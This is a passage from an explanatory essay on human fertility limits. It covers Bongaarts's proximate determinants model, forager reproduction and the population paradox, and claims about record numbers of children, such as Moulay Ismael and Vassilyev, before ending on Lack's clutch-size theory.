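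Most of the difference between the model and the Hutterites comes from the teenage years, where the model has 0.679 births a year and the Hutterites 0.300. Neither rate is reliable. Few Hutterites married in their teens, and the modelled rate may be too high because Bongaarts counts unmarried teenagers as sexually active if they are pregnant, which over-represents those who conceive easily. For historical populations in which few teenagers married, he used to recommend replacing the recorded rate with three-quarters of the rate at 20–24. That would raise the Hutterite total from 12.4 to 13.0 births. If breastfeeding explained all of the remaining gap between 13.0 and the model's 15.3, Hutterite mothers would have been infertile for about five months after each birth instead of 1.5, which seems entirely plausible.

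### Why women have fewer than fifteen births

Bongaarts used the total fecundity rate in a model that divides the gap between fifteen births and the actual number among four causes:

TFR = *C*<sub>m</sub> × *C*<sub>c</sub> × *C*<sub>i</sub> × *C*<sub>a</sub> × TF

Here TFR is the total fertility rate and TF is the total fecundity rate. Each *C* is an index equal to the fraction of births that remain after one cause has had its effect.

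- *C*<sub>m</sub> is the index of marriage. It is the proportion of women living with a partner, averaged over age groups, with more weight on the ages at which such women have most births. If every woman had a partner throughout her fertile years, it would be 1.
- *C*<sub>c</sub> is the index of contraception, 1 − 1.08*ue*, where *u* is the proportion of married women using contraception and *e* is the average effectiveness of their methods.
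- *C*<sub>i</sub> is the index of infertility after birth, 20 / (18.5 + *i*), where *i* is the number of months before a mother can conceive again. If *i* is 1.5, the index is 1. If breastfeeding or abstinence extends *i* to 18 months, the index is 0.55.
- *C*<sub>a</sub> is the index of abortion, TFR / (TFR + *b* × TAR), where TAR is the number of abortions per woman over a lifetime at current rates and *b* is the number of births that each abortion prevents.

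An abortion usually prevents less than one birth, because a woman can conceive again sooner after it than after carrying a baby to term. Bongaarts originally put *b*, the number of births prevented per abortion, at 0.4(1 + *u*), which ranges from 0.4 where nobody uses contraception to 0.8 where everybody does. His revised formula is 14 / (18.5 + *i*), because an abortion takes up about 14 months of a woman's reproductive life and a birth takes up 18.5 + *i* months.

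*Proximate Determinants* gives the constant in the index of contraception as 1.18, while Bongaarts gives 1.08 for his original model. The constant corrects for sterility, since women who cannot conceive do not need contraception and are less likely to use it. The index should reach zero when every fertile woman uses a perfect method, so the constant is roughly one divided by the proportion of married women who are fertile. A value of 1.08 implies that 93 per cent are fertile, and 1.18 implies 85 per cent. If 60 per cent of married women use methods that are 90 per cent effective, the index is 0.42 with the lower constant and 0.36 with the higher one, which means about 13 per cent fewer predicted births. Since Bongaarts devised the model, 1.08 is more likely to be the original value. The revised model replaces the constant with a correction that rises with age, from 0.62 in the late teens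 to 1.62 in the late forties.

The table below applies the model to four populations. The indices for South Korea and the United States come from Bongaarts's original work, as *Proximate Determinants* reproduces it, and those for Niger and Colombia come from his revision. The predictions use a total fecundity rate of 15.3 for the first pair and 15.4 for the second.

| Population | Marriage | Contraception | Infertility after birth | Abortion | Predicted births | Actual births |
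|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1960 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| United States, 1973 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Niger, 2012 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Colombia, 2010 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

For the United States, the calculation is 0.57 × 0.22 × 0.93 × 0.95 × 15.3 = 1.7. The number of births that each cause removes depends on the order of multiplication. If marriage comes first, it removes 43 per cent of 15.3, or 6.6 births. If contraception comes first, it leaves 3.4 births, and marriage then removes 1.4 of them. Logarithms avoid this problem because each index's logarithm adds the same amount to the total in any order. On this basis, contraception accounts for 69 per cent of the American gap, marriage for 26 per cent, breastfeeding for 3 per cent and abortion for 2 per cent.

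Women in South Korea in 1960 had about six births, close to the average for the 57 traditional societies. Contraception accounted for only 3 per cent of the gap between six births and the maximum of fifteen, and abortion for another 3 per cent. Marriage accounted for 34 per cent and infertility after birth for 60 per cent, as mothers went an average of 17.4 months after each birth before they could conceive again.

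The original model assumed that only women in a union have children, which is badly wrong in some countries. In Namibia, adding sexually active women outside unions raised the index of marriage from 0.30 to 0.74. Across the 36 countries, this and other changes reduced the standard deviation of the model's errors from 1.47 births to 0.61. An error of 0.61 births is tolerable for a country where women average six births, but too large for judging small differences between countries where women average two.

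The model can also estimate how many children women would have today if they gave up contraception and abortion and nothing else changed. For the United States in 1973, leaving out those two indices gives 0.57 × 0.93 × 15.3, or 8.1 births per woman. For the 36 developing countries, the average indices give about 6.7, not far from the 6.1 that Bentley and colleagues found in traditional societies. Both estimates are more likely too high than too low, because people who lost access to contraception would probably change their behaviour, perhaps by marrying later or having sex less often.

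Reaching fifteen births would require much more than giving up birth control. Women would have to find partners in their teens, keep them or replace them quickly, and stop breastfeeding almost at once after each birth. Infant formula and clean water now make such early weaning possible at little risk to the child. But Bentley and colleagues note that long breastfeeding is often essential where there is little else suitable to feed a baby. A mother there who weaned early to conceive sooner might have more births but fewer surviving children.

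## How many children did foraging ancestors raise to adulthood?

Humans lived by hunting and gathering until about 10,000 years ago, so natural selection shaped most human motives among foragers. The number of children foragers raised shows what those motives led to in the conditions in which they evolved. If foragers raised about two, a modern couple with two children have arguably done as well as their ancestors.

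Births and deaths leave few archaeological traces (Page and French, *Reconstructing prehistoric demography*), so researchers rely on anthropologists' twentieth-century studies of foraging peoples. *Longevity among hunter-gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan 2006) compared death rates across small societies and found full demographic studies of only five foraging peoples. The four best known are the !Kung, the Hadza, the Ache and the Agta.

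### How anthropologists collected the figures

Nancy Howell studied about 450 !Kung (also called Ju/'hoansi) in the Kalahari desert. Many of the adults had foraged for most of their lives, although the group by then lived near herders. She recorded 94 deaths in eleven years. Few people knew their ages, so she ranked them from youngest to oldest and fitted the ranking to a standard age distribution. Page and French object that this method assumes a stable population and imposes a pattern from Western life tables on foragers.

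Nicholas Blurton Jones and his colleagues counted about 750 Hadza in Tanzania in two censuses roughly fifteen years apart and traced the deaths in between. The Hadza got 5 to 10 per cent of their food from farmers. Blurton-Jones (2015), in *SI for ch8 Mortality*, calculated life expectancy at birth in four ways and got between 32.7 and 34.2 years, so the choice of method made little difference.

The Ache of Paraguay lived as mobile forest foragers until the 1970s. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado reconstructed births and deaths from that period using adults' reproductive histories. Their figures for the forest period leave out the years just after contact with outsiders, when about 40 per cent of the Ache died.

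Thomas Headland worked among the Agta of the Philippines from 1962 to 1986, concentrating on a group of about 200 people. He and John Early treated 1950 to 1965 as the group's foraging period, although the Agta had traded with farmers for centuries.

In groups this small, a few extra deaths can noticeably change the results. People also tend to forget babies who died, but forgetting one removes both a birth and a death from the count, so it distorts the number of births more than the number of children who grew up.

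### From births to grown children

In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, Gurven and Davison (2019) report that women who lived through their fertile years had an average of 4.3 births among the !Kung, 6.2 among the Hadza, 6.9 among the Agta and 8.2 among the Ache. The average across these four groups and the Hiwi of Venezuela is 6.2, slightly above the 5.6 for the foragers in the survey of 57 traditional societies.

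Gurven and Kaplan found that on average 58 per cent of forager children reached 15, and that 61 per cent of those reached 45. Page and French put survival to 15 a little lower, commonly at 45 to 55 per cent. With 6.2 births and 58 per cent survival, a woman who lived through her fertile years would have had 3.6 children who reached 15.

But many women died before the end of their fertile years, and the net reproduction rate allows for this. For the Hadza, the calculation starts from 6.2 births. Gurven and Davison assume 105 boys for every 100 girls, so dividing by 2.05 gives 3.02 daughters. The next step is to multiply by the chance that a newborn girl is alive at a typical age for having children. Gurven and Kaplan's averages give a rough value. The risk of death changes little between 15 and 40, so if 61 per cent of fifteen-year-olds reach 45, about 78 per cent (the square root of 0.61)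 should reach 30. A newborn girl's chance of reaching 30 is then 0.58 × 0.78, or 0.45, and the net reproduction rate is

3.02 × 0.45 = 1.37 daughters.

The Hadza survived somewhat better than the average forager, so their true net reproduction rate was higher. Using the Hadza's own death rates, Gurven and Davison calculated that births would have to fall to 67 per cent of their actual level for the population to stop growing. Growth stops at a net reproduction rate of 1, so the actual rate must be 1/0.67, or 1.49. We can check this with the growth formula *r* ≈ ln(*R*<sub>0</sub>)/*μ*, where *μ* is the average age of mothers when they give birth. The Hadza grew by 1.38 per cent a year, so *μ* would be ln(1.49)/0.0138 = 29 years, which is plausible.

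The same number, 1.49, is also the average number of daughters who grew up per Hadza woman who grew up herself. If 58 per cent of girls reach 15, those who do will have on average 1/0.58 times as many daughters as a newborn girl can expect, but only 58 per cent of these daughters will reach 15, so the two factors cancel out. If sons survived about as well as daughters, a woman who grew up had on average 3.0 grown children altogether.

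The table below uses the same method for all five groups. The first three columns of figures come from Gurven and Davison, and the last two follow from their calculations.

| Group | Births per woman who lived through her fertile years | Life expectancy at birth | Growth per year | Net reproduction rate | Grown children per woman who grew up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| !Kung | 4.3 | 33.9 | 0.17% | 1.05 | 2.1 |
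| Hiwi | 5.5 | 27.1 | 0.39% | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| Agta | 6.9 | 21.2 | 0.50% | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| Hadza | 6.2 | 34.7 | 1.38% | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| Ache | 8.2 | 37.4 | 2.64% | 2.17 | 4.3 |

Agta women had 60 per cent more births than !Kung women but raised only about 10 per cent more children to adulthood, because a much larger share of Agta children died young.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Bentley and colleagues mention a suspicion that sexually transmitted disease had lowered !Kung fertility. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, report that the Agta population grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1965, nearly three times Gurven and Davison's figure. They calculated this rate from changes in population size, which also reflect migration. If births and deaths alone had produced that growth, Agta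 women would have raised an average of about 3.0 children to adulthood.

### Why the long-run average was about two

Growth as fast as the Hadza's cannot have lasted. Even at the !Kung's slower growth rate of 0.17 per cent a year, 100 people would become 7.5 billion in less than 11,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years.

Bentley and colleagues estimate that the human population grew by less than 0.01 per cent a year during most of prehistory. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites a lower estimate of 0.001 to 0.003 per cent for the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. These rates are rough, but the population could not have stayed so small for so long if it had grown much faster.

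Growth this slow almost determines the average number of children who reached adulthood per woman. Every woman who grew up was also somebody's daughter, so over a very long period the number of women who grew up must nearly equal the number of grown daughters they had. The two totals differ only because the first generation's mothers and the last generation's daughters fall outside the period. The average woman who grew up therefore had about one daughter and one son who also grew up. With 29 years between generations and growth of 0.01 per cent a year, the figure is 1.003 daughters.

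This argument holds even if the population rose and collapsed many times, as long as neither the first nor the last generation was large compared with all the others combined.

### The forager population paradox

The average woman in prehistory therefore raised about two children to adulthood, compared with between 2.1 and 4.3 in the five groups. Blurton Jones called the mismatch between observed and long-run population growth the "forager population paradox."

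Page and French think it unlikely that foragers deliberately held their numbers down, especially by killing newborn girls, as an older explanation proposed. The highest reported rates of infanticide come from the Arctic, and those reports were probably exaggerated. A custom of having fewer children for the good of the group would also tend to disappear, for the same reasons as the imaginary gene B discussed earlier. Parents may sometimes have killed babies for their own reasons rather than to regulate the population.

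Gurven and Davison tested whether harder lives in the past could have prevented population growth, using ten small societies, including the five groups of foragers. To stop the average society from growing, births would have to fall from 6.0 to 3.8 per woman, or death rates would have to rise by about 70 per cent, cutting life expectancy from 35 years to 21. Neither change seems likely by itself. Of 75 small societies without modern birth control, only seven had fewer than four births per woman, and in one of those, the Efe of central Africa, infection had left many women sterile. Ordinary good and bad years couldn't have stopped growth either, because for the average forager group, the variation over time would have to be 32 times as large as the differences between societies.

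Population crashes are a more promising explanation. A group that grows by 1 per cent a year for 36 years and then loses 30 per cent of its members returns to its original size. In 117 epidemics that followed contact with outsiders in Amazonia, an average of about 30 per cent of the population died. But people had no previous exposure to these diseases, so the epidemics were probably worse than most prehistoric ones.

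Gurven and Davison also calculated how often crashes would have to occur to prevent long-run growth. In their most severe case, a crash multiplies children's risk of death by five and adults' by twenty for a year. The !Kung would need one every 110 years, the Agta every 49, the Hadza every 13 and the Ache every 7. Many people would have lived through crashes as frequent as the last two, but Gurven says in UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* that several of the groups had no huge catastrophe in the past 100 years.

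Gurven and Davison prefer an explanation that combines crashes with somewhat harder ordinary conditions. If the average forager group had five births per woman instead of 6.2, and death rates 20 per cent higher, the most severe crashes would need to happen only every 120 years instead of every 21. This is much easier to believe, although there is no independent evidence that prehistoric crashes happened at that rate.

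Crashes would also explain why anthropologists mostly find growing populations. If a group grows slowly for decades and then shrinks within a few years, a visitor will usually arrive while it is growing. Recent history also made growth more likely. The Ache expanded into territory that opened up after many Paraguayans died in the Chaco War of the 1930s, the Hadza benefited when colonial rule stopped neighbouring herders from invading, and many other foragers were recovering from losses under colonialism.

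Foraging populations have also grown fast without modern peace and medicine. Tallavaara and Jørgensen used tax records to follow the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland from the 1550s, when they still lived mainly by hunting and gathering. The number of Sámi grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year at times and fell sharply at others. War caused one crash in Finland between 1577 and 1590. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed a period of rapid growth, and people at the time complained of hunger and scarce game. The records mostly count adult men, so migration may account for some of the changes, but they are hard to reconcile with a population whose size stayed nearly constant.

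Estimates from radiocarbon dates put prehistoric population growth at between 0 and about 0.3 per cent a year, but such low rates are compatible with either steady numbers or repeated booms and crashes. Researchers assume that more people leave more datable remains, so they use the number of dates from each period to track the population. Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested this method on an imaginary population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years. They drew 5,000 dates from it, added realistic errors and reconstructed its history. The reconstruction showed the long-run average but missed nearly all the rises and falls.

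Tallavaara and Jørgensen think food supply set the long-run average. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe across the last glacial-interglacial transition* starts from a similar idea, that foragers' numbers grow by default until something scarce stops them. Page and French, by contrast, say foragers have rarely strained their resources. Both could be right if war and disease usually kept numbers below what the land could feed, so that hunger mattered only occasionally.

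The paradox makes it hard to say how a typical prehistoric woman lived, but it doesn't cast doubt on the average of two children raised to adulthood. Population crashes, lower fertility and higher mortality could each have produced that average.

### Do parents of two match their ancestors?

The average of two grown children covers every woman who grew up, including those who died at 20 and those who had no children. If one woman in five had no grown children, the others had 2.5 on average. A modern mother of two therefore matches the average ancestral woman but has fewer children than the average ancestral woman who raised any to adulthood.

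Some forager women died before the end of their fertile years, so those who survived had to raise more than two children on average to keep the population stable. Gurven and Davison calculate that the average forager group would have stopped growing if births had fallen to 4.5 per woman and death rates had stayed the same. With 58 per cent of children reaching 15, a woman who lived through her fertile years would then have had 2.6 grown children on average. Nearly all women in rich countries live that long, so 2.6 is a fairer comparison for them than 2. A woman with two children falls 23 per cent short of it, and where fertility is below replacement, the average woman has fewer than two.

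A bigger problem is that we can infer very little about ancestral motives from the average of two. If foragers had wanted children twice as much and had twice as many babies, the long-run average would still have been about two, because more people would have died. Gurven and Davison's figures show that a population with zero growth might have five births per woman and a life expectancy of 26, or 2.1 births per woman and a life expectancy of over 85.

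People's responses to better conditions are more informative. Page and French describe a study of 117 Agta women in 2013–14. Mothers who had stayed in one camp for two years had almost two more births than mothers who had moved, apparently because they were better nourished. Women who spent over three-quarters of their working time foraging had 1.4 fewer births than the other women, after adjusting for age. Settled mothers may have differed in other ways, and having many children might discourage moving. But scarcity also reduced births among the Hadza, whose fertility rate fell to about 4 in an extremely dry year.

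Deaths limited family size even more directly. Hawks reports in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers* that disease caused 75 to 85 per cent of deaths among the Hadza, !Kung and Agta. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children and Parents*, a simulation study, estimates that !Kung mothers had about four children, of whom about half survived and had children themselves. A modern mother who has two children and loses neither has about as many surviving children from half as many births.

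For people who are well fed and rarely lose a child, the Hadza's 3.0 children raised to adulthood or the Ache's 4.3 is a better ancestral comparison than two. Even these figures may be too low, because modern conditions are far better than any forager's. A woman who had children at the Hadza rate and lost almost none of them would raise about six. The true number might be a little lower, since some Hadza women probably had their next child sooner because a baby had died.

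Modern parents of two thus raise about as many children as their ancestors did, but largely because they limit births, whereas foragers lost children to disease and had fewer when food was short. Foragers spent more of their lives pregnant or breastfeeding. That doesn't prove they wanted more children than modern people do, because without effective contraception they would have had many births whether they wanted them or not.

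## How many children have the most prolific people in history had?

Textbooks on evolution often cite Moulay Ismael, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, as an example of how many children one man can have. The usual figure is 888, which long appeared in the Guinness Book of Records. If it is right, he had almost sixty times the modelled maximum for a woman, which is about fifteen children.

### The evidence about Moulay Ismael

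Sources disagree about how many children Moulay Ismail of Morocco had. Guinness World Records' *Greatest number of descendants* now gives him a reputed 525 sons and 342 daughters by 1703 (867 children), and a 700th son in 1721. In *The man with 1000 children*, the anthropologist Greg Downey (2014) mentions a Guinness estimate of 1,042.

Another figure comes from Dominique Busnot, a French priest who visited Morocco in 1704, 1708 and 1712. *The Case of Moulay Ismael* (Oberzaucher and Grammer, 2014) cites his 1704 report that the sultan had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Midwives smothered the concubines' daughters at birth. To include the girls, the paper raises the total to 1,171 by assuming the usual ratio of 105 boys to 100 girls. Even if this estimate is right, nearly half of the children were killed at birth. Many articles repeat 1,171 as if it were a count.

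The two reports are hard to reconcile. *The offspring sex ratio at birth* (Saadat, 2024) attributes the count of 525 sons and 342 daughters to Busnot as well. But four wives could not have had 342 daughters, so either the midwives spared many of the concubines' daughters or at least one of the reports is wrong. The sultan would also have had to father 75 sons between 1703 and 1704, after averaging 17 a year until then.

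Busnot had a motive to make the sultan look monstrous, because he had come to ransom Christian captives. The full title of Busnot's *Histoire du regne de Mouley Ismael* (1714) mentions the "cruel persecution" of Christian slaves, and the book ends with a long tract on the Church's tradition of ransoming them. Some historians think Europeans greatly exaggerated the number of Christian slaves the sultan held. Europeans may also have exaggerated the number of his children.

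Other writers may have inflated such numbers to flatter rulers. Yabiladi's *Did a Marinid sultan surpass Moulay Ismail as Morocco's most fertile ruler?* describes a claim that Abu Hasan, a fourteenth-century sultan of Morocco, had 1,862 children, counting miscarriages. No other record supports the claim, which comes from a historian who had found refuge in Morocco and wrote half a century after Abu Hasan's death.

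Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia from 1797 to 1834, is a better-documented case. Saadat found that two Persian historians, both writing within about twenty years of the shah's death, credited him with 260 children, of whom 55 sons and 46 daughters outlived him. One also recorded 157 of his wives. The two historians may have relied on the same source, but people at the time could have checked a list of a hundred living princes and princesses fairly easily. If most of the other 159 children died young, as most Persian children did at the time, somewhat more than 100 reached adulthood.

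### Could one man have had 1,171 children?

In 1998 the psychologist Dorothy Einon argued that Moulay Ismael was unlikely to have had even 888 children. She assumed that women are fertile 12.5 per cent of the time, that 8 per cent of women are infertile, that sex at a fertile time leads to conception in 58 per cent of cases, and that 15 to 20 per cent of pregnancies fail. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that one act of sex leads to a birth:

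0.125 × 0.92 × 0.58 × 0.825 = 0.055.

At that rate, 1,171 births in 32 years would take about 21,300 acts of sex, or 1.8 a day. R. G. Gould replied in 2000 that Einon had underestimated both how long sperm survive and how often women's cycles are fertile.

Oberzaucher and Grammer tried to settle the question with a computer simulation of the 32 years between the sultan's accession at 25 and Busnot's first visit. The simulated harem had 504 women, each starting at a random point in her menstrual cycle, and the chance of conception depended on the day of the cycle. A woman who conceived left the pool for 18 months, to allow for pregnancy and breastfeeding.

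The daily chances of conception came from three older models. The Wilcox–Weinberg model uses data from couples in a general medical study, and the Barrett–Marshall model uses data from couples who tracked the woman's temperature to avoid pregnancy. All the women in both groups had already had a child. Jöchle's 1973 model uses data from German soldiers' wives, who saw their husbands only between postings during the world wars, and from pregnancies caused by rape. Jöchle concluded that infrequent sex and strong emotion might trigger ovulation.

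The table below gives the main results. The "adjustments" are a ban on sex during menstruation, a slight preference for women who are ovulating, and losses from miscarriage and child mortality.

| | Wilcox–Weinberg | Barrett–Marshall | Jöchle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of sex per day needed for 1,171 children, women chosen at random | 1.97 | 2.30 | 0.83 |
| The same, with adjustments | 1.43 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
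| Children from one act per day, with adjustments | 802 | 713 | 1,387 |
| The same, with the man's fertility declining with age | 617 | 547 | 1,066 |
| The same, with no preference for ovulating women | 415 | 367 | 898 |

Live Science's *Sultan of Schwing* reported that the sultan needed sex 0.83 to 1.43 times a day to father 1,171 children. That range excludes the Barrett–Marshall result and does not account for ageing. When Oberzaucher and Grammer reduced the sultan's fertility by 1.52 per cent a year, sex once a day did not produce that many children under any of the models. If births rise in proportion to how often he had sex, he would have needed it about 1.1 times a day under Jöchle's model, 1.9 under Wilcox–Weinberg and 2.1 under Barrett–Marshall.

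Nobody knows whether a man could stay fertile while having sex twice a day for three decades. Oberzaucher and Grammer assumed that frequent sex doesn't make sperm less potent, but Downey is not convinced. He describes an experiment in which men ejaculated every eight hours. Their sperm counts fell from nearly 300 million to about 100 million the second time, and to 50 million or fewer from the third time on, which is close to the level that doctors consider subfertile. Twice a day is less demanding, but the sultan would have had to maintain that rate through illness, military campaigns and middle age.

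Oberzaucher and Grammer think Jöchle's model fits a harem best, because each woman would rarely have had sex. But that model has the weakest evidence. For example, a collection of pregnancies caused by rape can't show how often rape causes pregnancy.

The study is best known for finding that the sultan needed only 65 to 110 women, meaning that larger harems added no more children in the simulation. With Jöchle's model, the curve that Oberzaucher and Grammer fitted to their results gives about 1,270 children for 110 women. But it gives only about 520 for 70 women with Wilcox–Weinberg, and about 440 for 65 women with Barrett–Marshall. In those two cases, how often he had sex limited the total, so a larger harem would not have helped. He also had roughly a third fewer children in versions of the simulation where he fell in love.

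A simulation can count strongly against a historical claim if no reasonable assumptions produce the reported number, but it can't show that the claim is true. If Busnot had reported 300 sons instead of 600, that number would also have been possible in the same simulation, and easier to reach. Oberzaucher and Grammer conclude only that the reports could be true, which is fair. Moulay Ismael probably had several hundred children, but the evidence for more than a thousand is one visitor's report and an assumed number of murdered girls.

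### The record for a woman

The most children claimed for one woman is 69, born to the first wife of Feodor Vassilyev, a peasant from Shuya in Russia. She supposedly had 27 pregnancies between 1725 and 1765, which produced 16 pairs of twins, 7 sets of triplets and 4 sets of quadruplets. Downey gives the total as 67, but the multiple births he lists add up to 69.

The first published account, in London's *The Gentleman's Magazine* in 1783, relied on a letter from an English merchant in St Petersburg. No record gives the children's names or dates of birth. When the French Academy of Sciences tried to verify the story in the nineteenth century, its contact in St Petersburg replied that there was no need to investigate, because members of the family still lived in Moscow and had received favours from the government. In 1933 the geneticist Julia Bell concluded that the case "must be regarded as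 under suspicion".

The details are also very improbable. Roughly one natural pregnancy in 80 produces twins. Even if each of the first wife's pregnancies had had a one in two chance of being a multiple birth, the chance of 27 in a row would have been one in 134 million. All eight of Vassilyev's second wife's pregnancies were supposedly multiple births too, although a woman's chance of having non-identical twins depends mainly on her own biology. If the first wife began at 15, she was 55 when she had her last children. Supposedly 67 of her 69 babies survived infancy, which would have been remarkable in eighteenth-century Russia even for babies born singly.

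The claim is therefore almost certainly false, or at least badly garbled. Some women have more than fifteen births, but there is no good evidence that any woman has had more than sixty.

### Genghis Khan's lineage

Geneticists can find prolific male lines without relying on chroniclers. A man passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so his descendants through unbroken lines of sons all have nearly the same one. Copying errors gradually add small differences. Researchers often compare sites where a short piece of DNA repeats, because the number of repeats changes relatively often. If many men have the same combination of repeat numbers, and many others have combinations that differ by only one or two repeats, one man's male line probably expanded quickly.

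*The Connection of the Genetic, Cultural and Geographic Landscapes of Transoxiana* used this method on men from Central Asia. The researchers identified combinations at 15 sites that more than ten men shared, and formed clusters by adding related combinations fewer than five mutations away. They assumed a mutation rate of 0.0021 per site per generation, or 0.0315 for all 15 sites. If the men in a cluster are on average 0.8 mutations away from its most common combination, and that combination was the founder's, he lived about 0.8/0.0315 = 25.4 generations ago. That is about 760 years at 30 years per generation, or 635 years at 25. The study dated its clusters to roughly 600 to 1,100 years ago, with margins of error of 200 years or more, so the dates alone aren't precise enough to identify a particular ruler.

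In 2003, Tatiana Zerjal and colleagues attributed one very large cluster of Y chromosomes to Genghis Khan, who lived from 1162 to 1227, and his male relatives. According to *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes*, the cluster extends from the Pacific to the Caspian Sea and includes about 0.5 per cent of the world's men, or some 20 million today. It includes 8 per cent of men in the part of Asia where it is found. Oberzaucher and Grammer mistakenly write that 8 per cent of all Asian men descend from this family, which would be nearly 5 per cent of the world's men.

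The link to Genghis Khan is doubtful, because nobody has a confirmed sample of his DNA. *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes* points out that the cluster is most common among the Kereys, a tribe in Kazakhstan, where 76.5 per cent of men have it. The Kereys are unlikely to have got it from Genghis Khan, so it may not have come from his family. *Y-Chromosomal insights into the paternal genealogy of the Kerey tribe* (Zhabagin, Bukayev and colleagues, 2024) also questions an earlier idea that the Kereys descend from his stepfather.

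*Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* proposes that Genghis Khan belonged to a different male line. The researchers analysed five bodies from graves in eastern Mongolia, which they believe belonged to the imperial family. The men had a type of Y chromosome now most common in western Eurasia. This evidence isn't strong either. Four of the bodies were either a mother and three sons or four full siblings, so the men's Y chromosomes may all have come from one father, who may not have been related to Genghis Khan through the male line.

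Even if the attribution is correct, we can't infer from it how many children he had. For one man to have 20 million descendants in the male line after 27 generations, or about 800 years, the men in the line need to average only 1.86 sons who continue it. If the founder had 100 such sons, later generations would still need to average 1.6. Most of the growth would therefore have come from his descendants, whose inherited rank may have helped them have large families for centuries.

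A family can grow to hundreds of people over several generations without any man in it fathering an exceptional number of children. Guinness World Records also lists Samuel Mast of Pennsylvania, who had 824 living descendants when he died in 1992 at 96. That is nearly as many as the 867 children in its entry for Moulay Ismael, but only 11 of the 824 were Mast's own children. Another 97 were grandchildren and 634 were great-grandchildren.

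### Power and male reproduction

Pregnancy limits how much the number of children can vary between women, but a man can have children with many women at once. In her 1986 book *Despotism and Differential Reproduction*, the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared societies with weak and strong rulers and argued that powerful men used their position to monopolise women. Downey quotes her later suggestion that an exceptionally successful son might "father hundreds (thousands?) of children". She also reported that the Chinese emperor Fei-ti slept with each of his women only on the fifth day after menstruation. If that is true, he may have been trying to have as many children as possible, rather than just wanting sex.

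An invented population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, where every woman has four children, shows the effect on the variance. If everyone lives in couples, every man also has four children, and the variance is zero for both sexes. If ten rulers instead take 50 women each, each ruler has 200 children, 500 other men have four each, and 490 men have none. The average man still has four children and the variance among women is still zero, but the variance among men rises to 392, nearly all of it due to the ten rulers.

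Most human societies are much less unequal than this. Among foragers, typically only about 3 per cent of marriages involve a man with more than one wife, so few ancestral men can have had families as large as a sultan's. *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* (Borgerhoff Mulder, 2024) concludes that researchers still have a surprisingly limited general understanding of how much reproduction varies within either sex.

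In modern societies, high status may no longer bring men more children. *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* found no correlation between men's status and their number of children in one such society. Higher-status men did have more sex, and the study estimated that this would have given them more children without contraception.

Births in royal harems depended on coercion, because concubines were enslaved and could not refuse the ruler. According to Oberzaucher and Grammer's summary of Busnot, Moulay Ismael strangled women he suspected of adultery, or cut off their breasts or tore out their teeth. Women had to leave the harem at 30, but these punishments still applied to them afterward. Men faced death for looking at his wives or concubines. Downey remarks that he needed an army of 100,000 soldiers to have 1,000 children.

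This violence increased one man's number of children but reduced the women's. Downey notes that because women had to leave at 30, keeping 500 at a time might have taken more than 4,000 over the sultan's lifetime. If 4,000 women had 1,171 children between them, they averaged about 0.3 each. At the 6.1 births per woman typical of traditional societies, they would have had about 24,000. The true loss was probably smaller, since he went on having children after 1704 and some women may have had children after leaving. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have kept far more women than he needed partly to stop other men from having children with them, which would have increased his relative fitness without giving him more children.

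### Why the records cannot be a baseline for everyone

Moulay Ismael's total overstates what an ambitious man could have expected, because he was extraordinarily lucky. Suppose a man who tries to become a sultan has one chance in a million of succeeding and fathering 1,000 children. This adds only 0.001 to his expected number of children. If the attempt also gives him a one-in-ten chance of dying before he has the three children he would otherwise have had, that risk lowers the expected number by 0.3.

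For a whole population, there is a stricter limit. Because every child has one father and one mother,

*N*<sub>men</sub> × (average per man) = *N*<sub>women</sub> × (average per woman).

In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the average man has as many children as the average woman, even if some men have children with many women and others have none. Sperm donation lets a man have many children without a harem, but it doesn't change this. For every man to have 1,171 children while women averaged fifteen, there would have to be 78 women for each man.

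## Does having the most children leave the most descendants?

A couple who have fifteen children may raise fewer to adulthood than a couple who have ten, because food and care that go to one child cannot go to another. If so, the number of births that leaves the most descendants would be a better baseline than the largest possible number.

Write *n* for the number of offspring and *s*(*n*) for the fraction of them who survive in a family of that size. The number of survivors is

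*n* × *s*(*n*).

Suppose a bird can lay up to nine eggs. Each chick's chance of surviving is 90 per cent in a brood of one and falls by 10 percentage points for every extra chick. Four chicks then give 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 survivors on average, five give 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and nine give only 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the best number is five. A sixth chick would add 0.4 survivors on average, but it would also lower the other five chicks' chances by 10 points each, a loss of 0.5, so the parents would have 0.1 fewer survivors overall.

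### Clutch size in birds

The ornithologist David Lack put forward this argument in the 1940s. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) explains that biologists had thought that, where many young died, birds laid large clutches because the species needed them to. Lack answered that selection works on individuals, so birds that lay fewer eggs than the best number soon lose out to those that lay more. He expected the usual clutch to be the largest that parents can feed on average. According to *A genetic tool to manipulate litter size*, biologists now call the clutch that produces the most fledglings the "Lack clutch".

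Lack moved newly hatched chicks between nests to test whether birds already lay the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young. If they do, both enlarged and reduced broods should have fewer survivors than untouched ones. Some later experiments found this, but in others the enlarged broods had the most survivors, and occasionally the reduced ones did.

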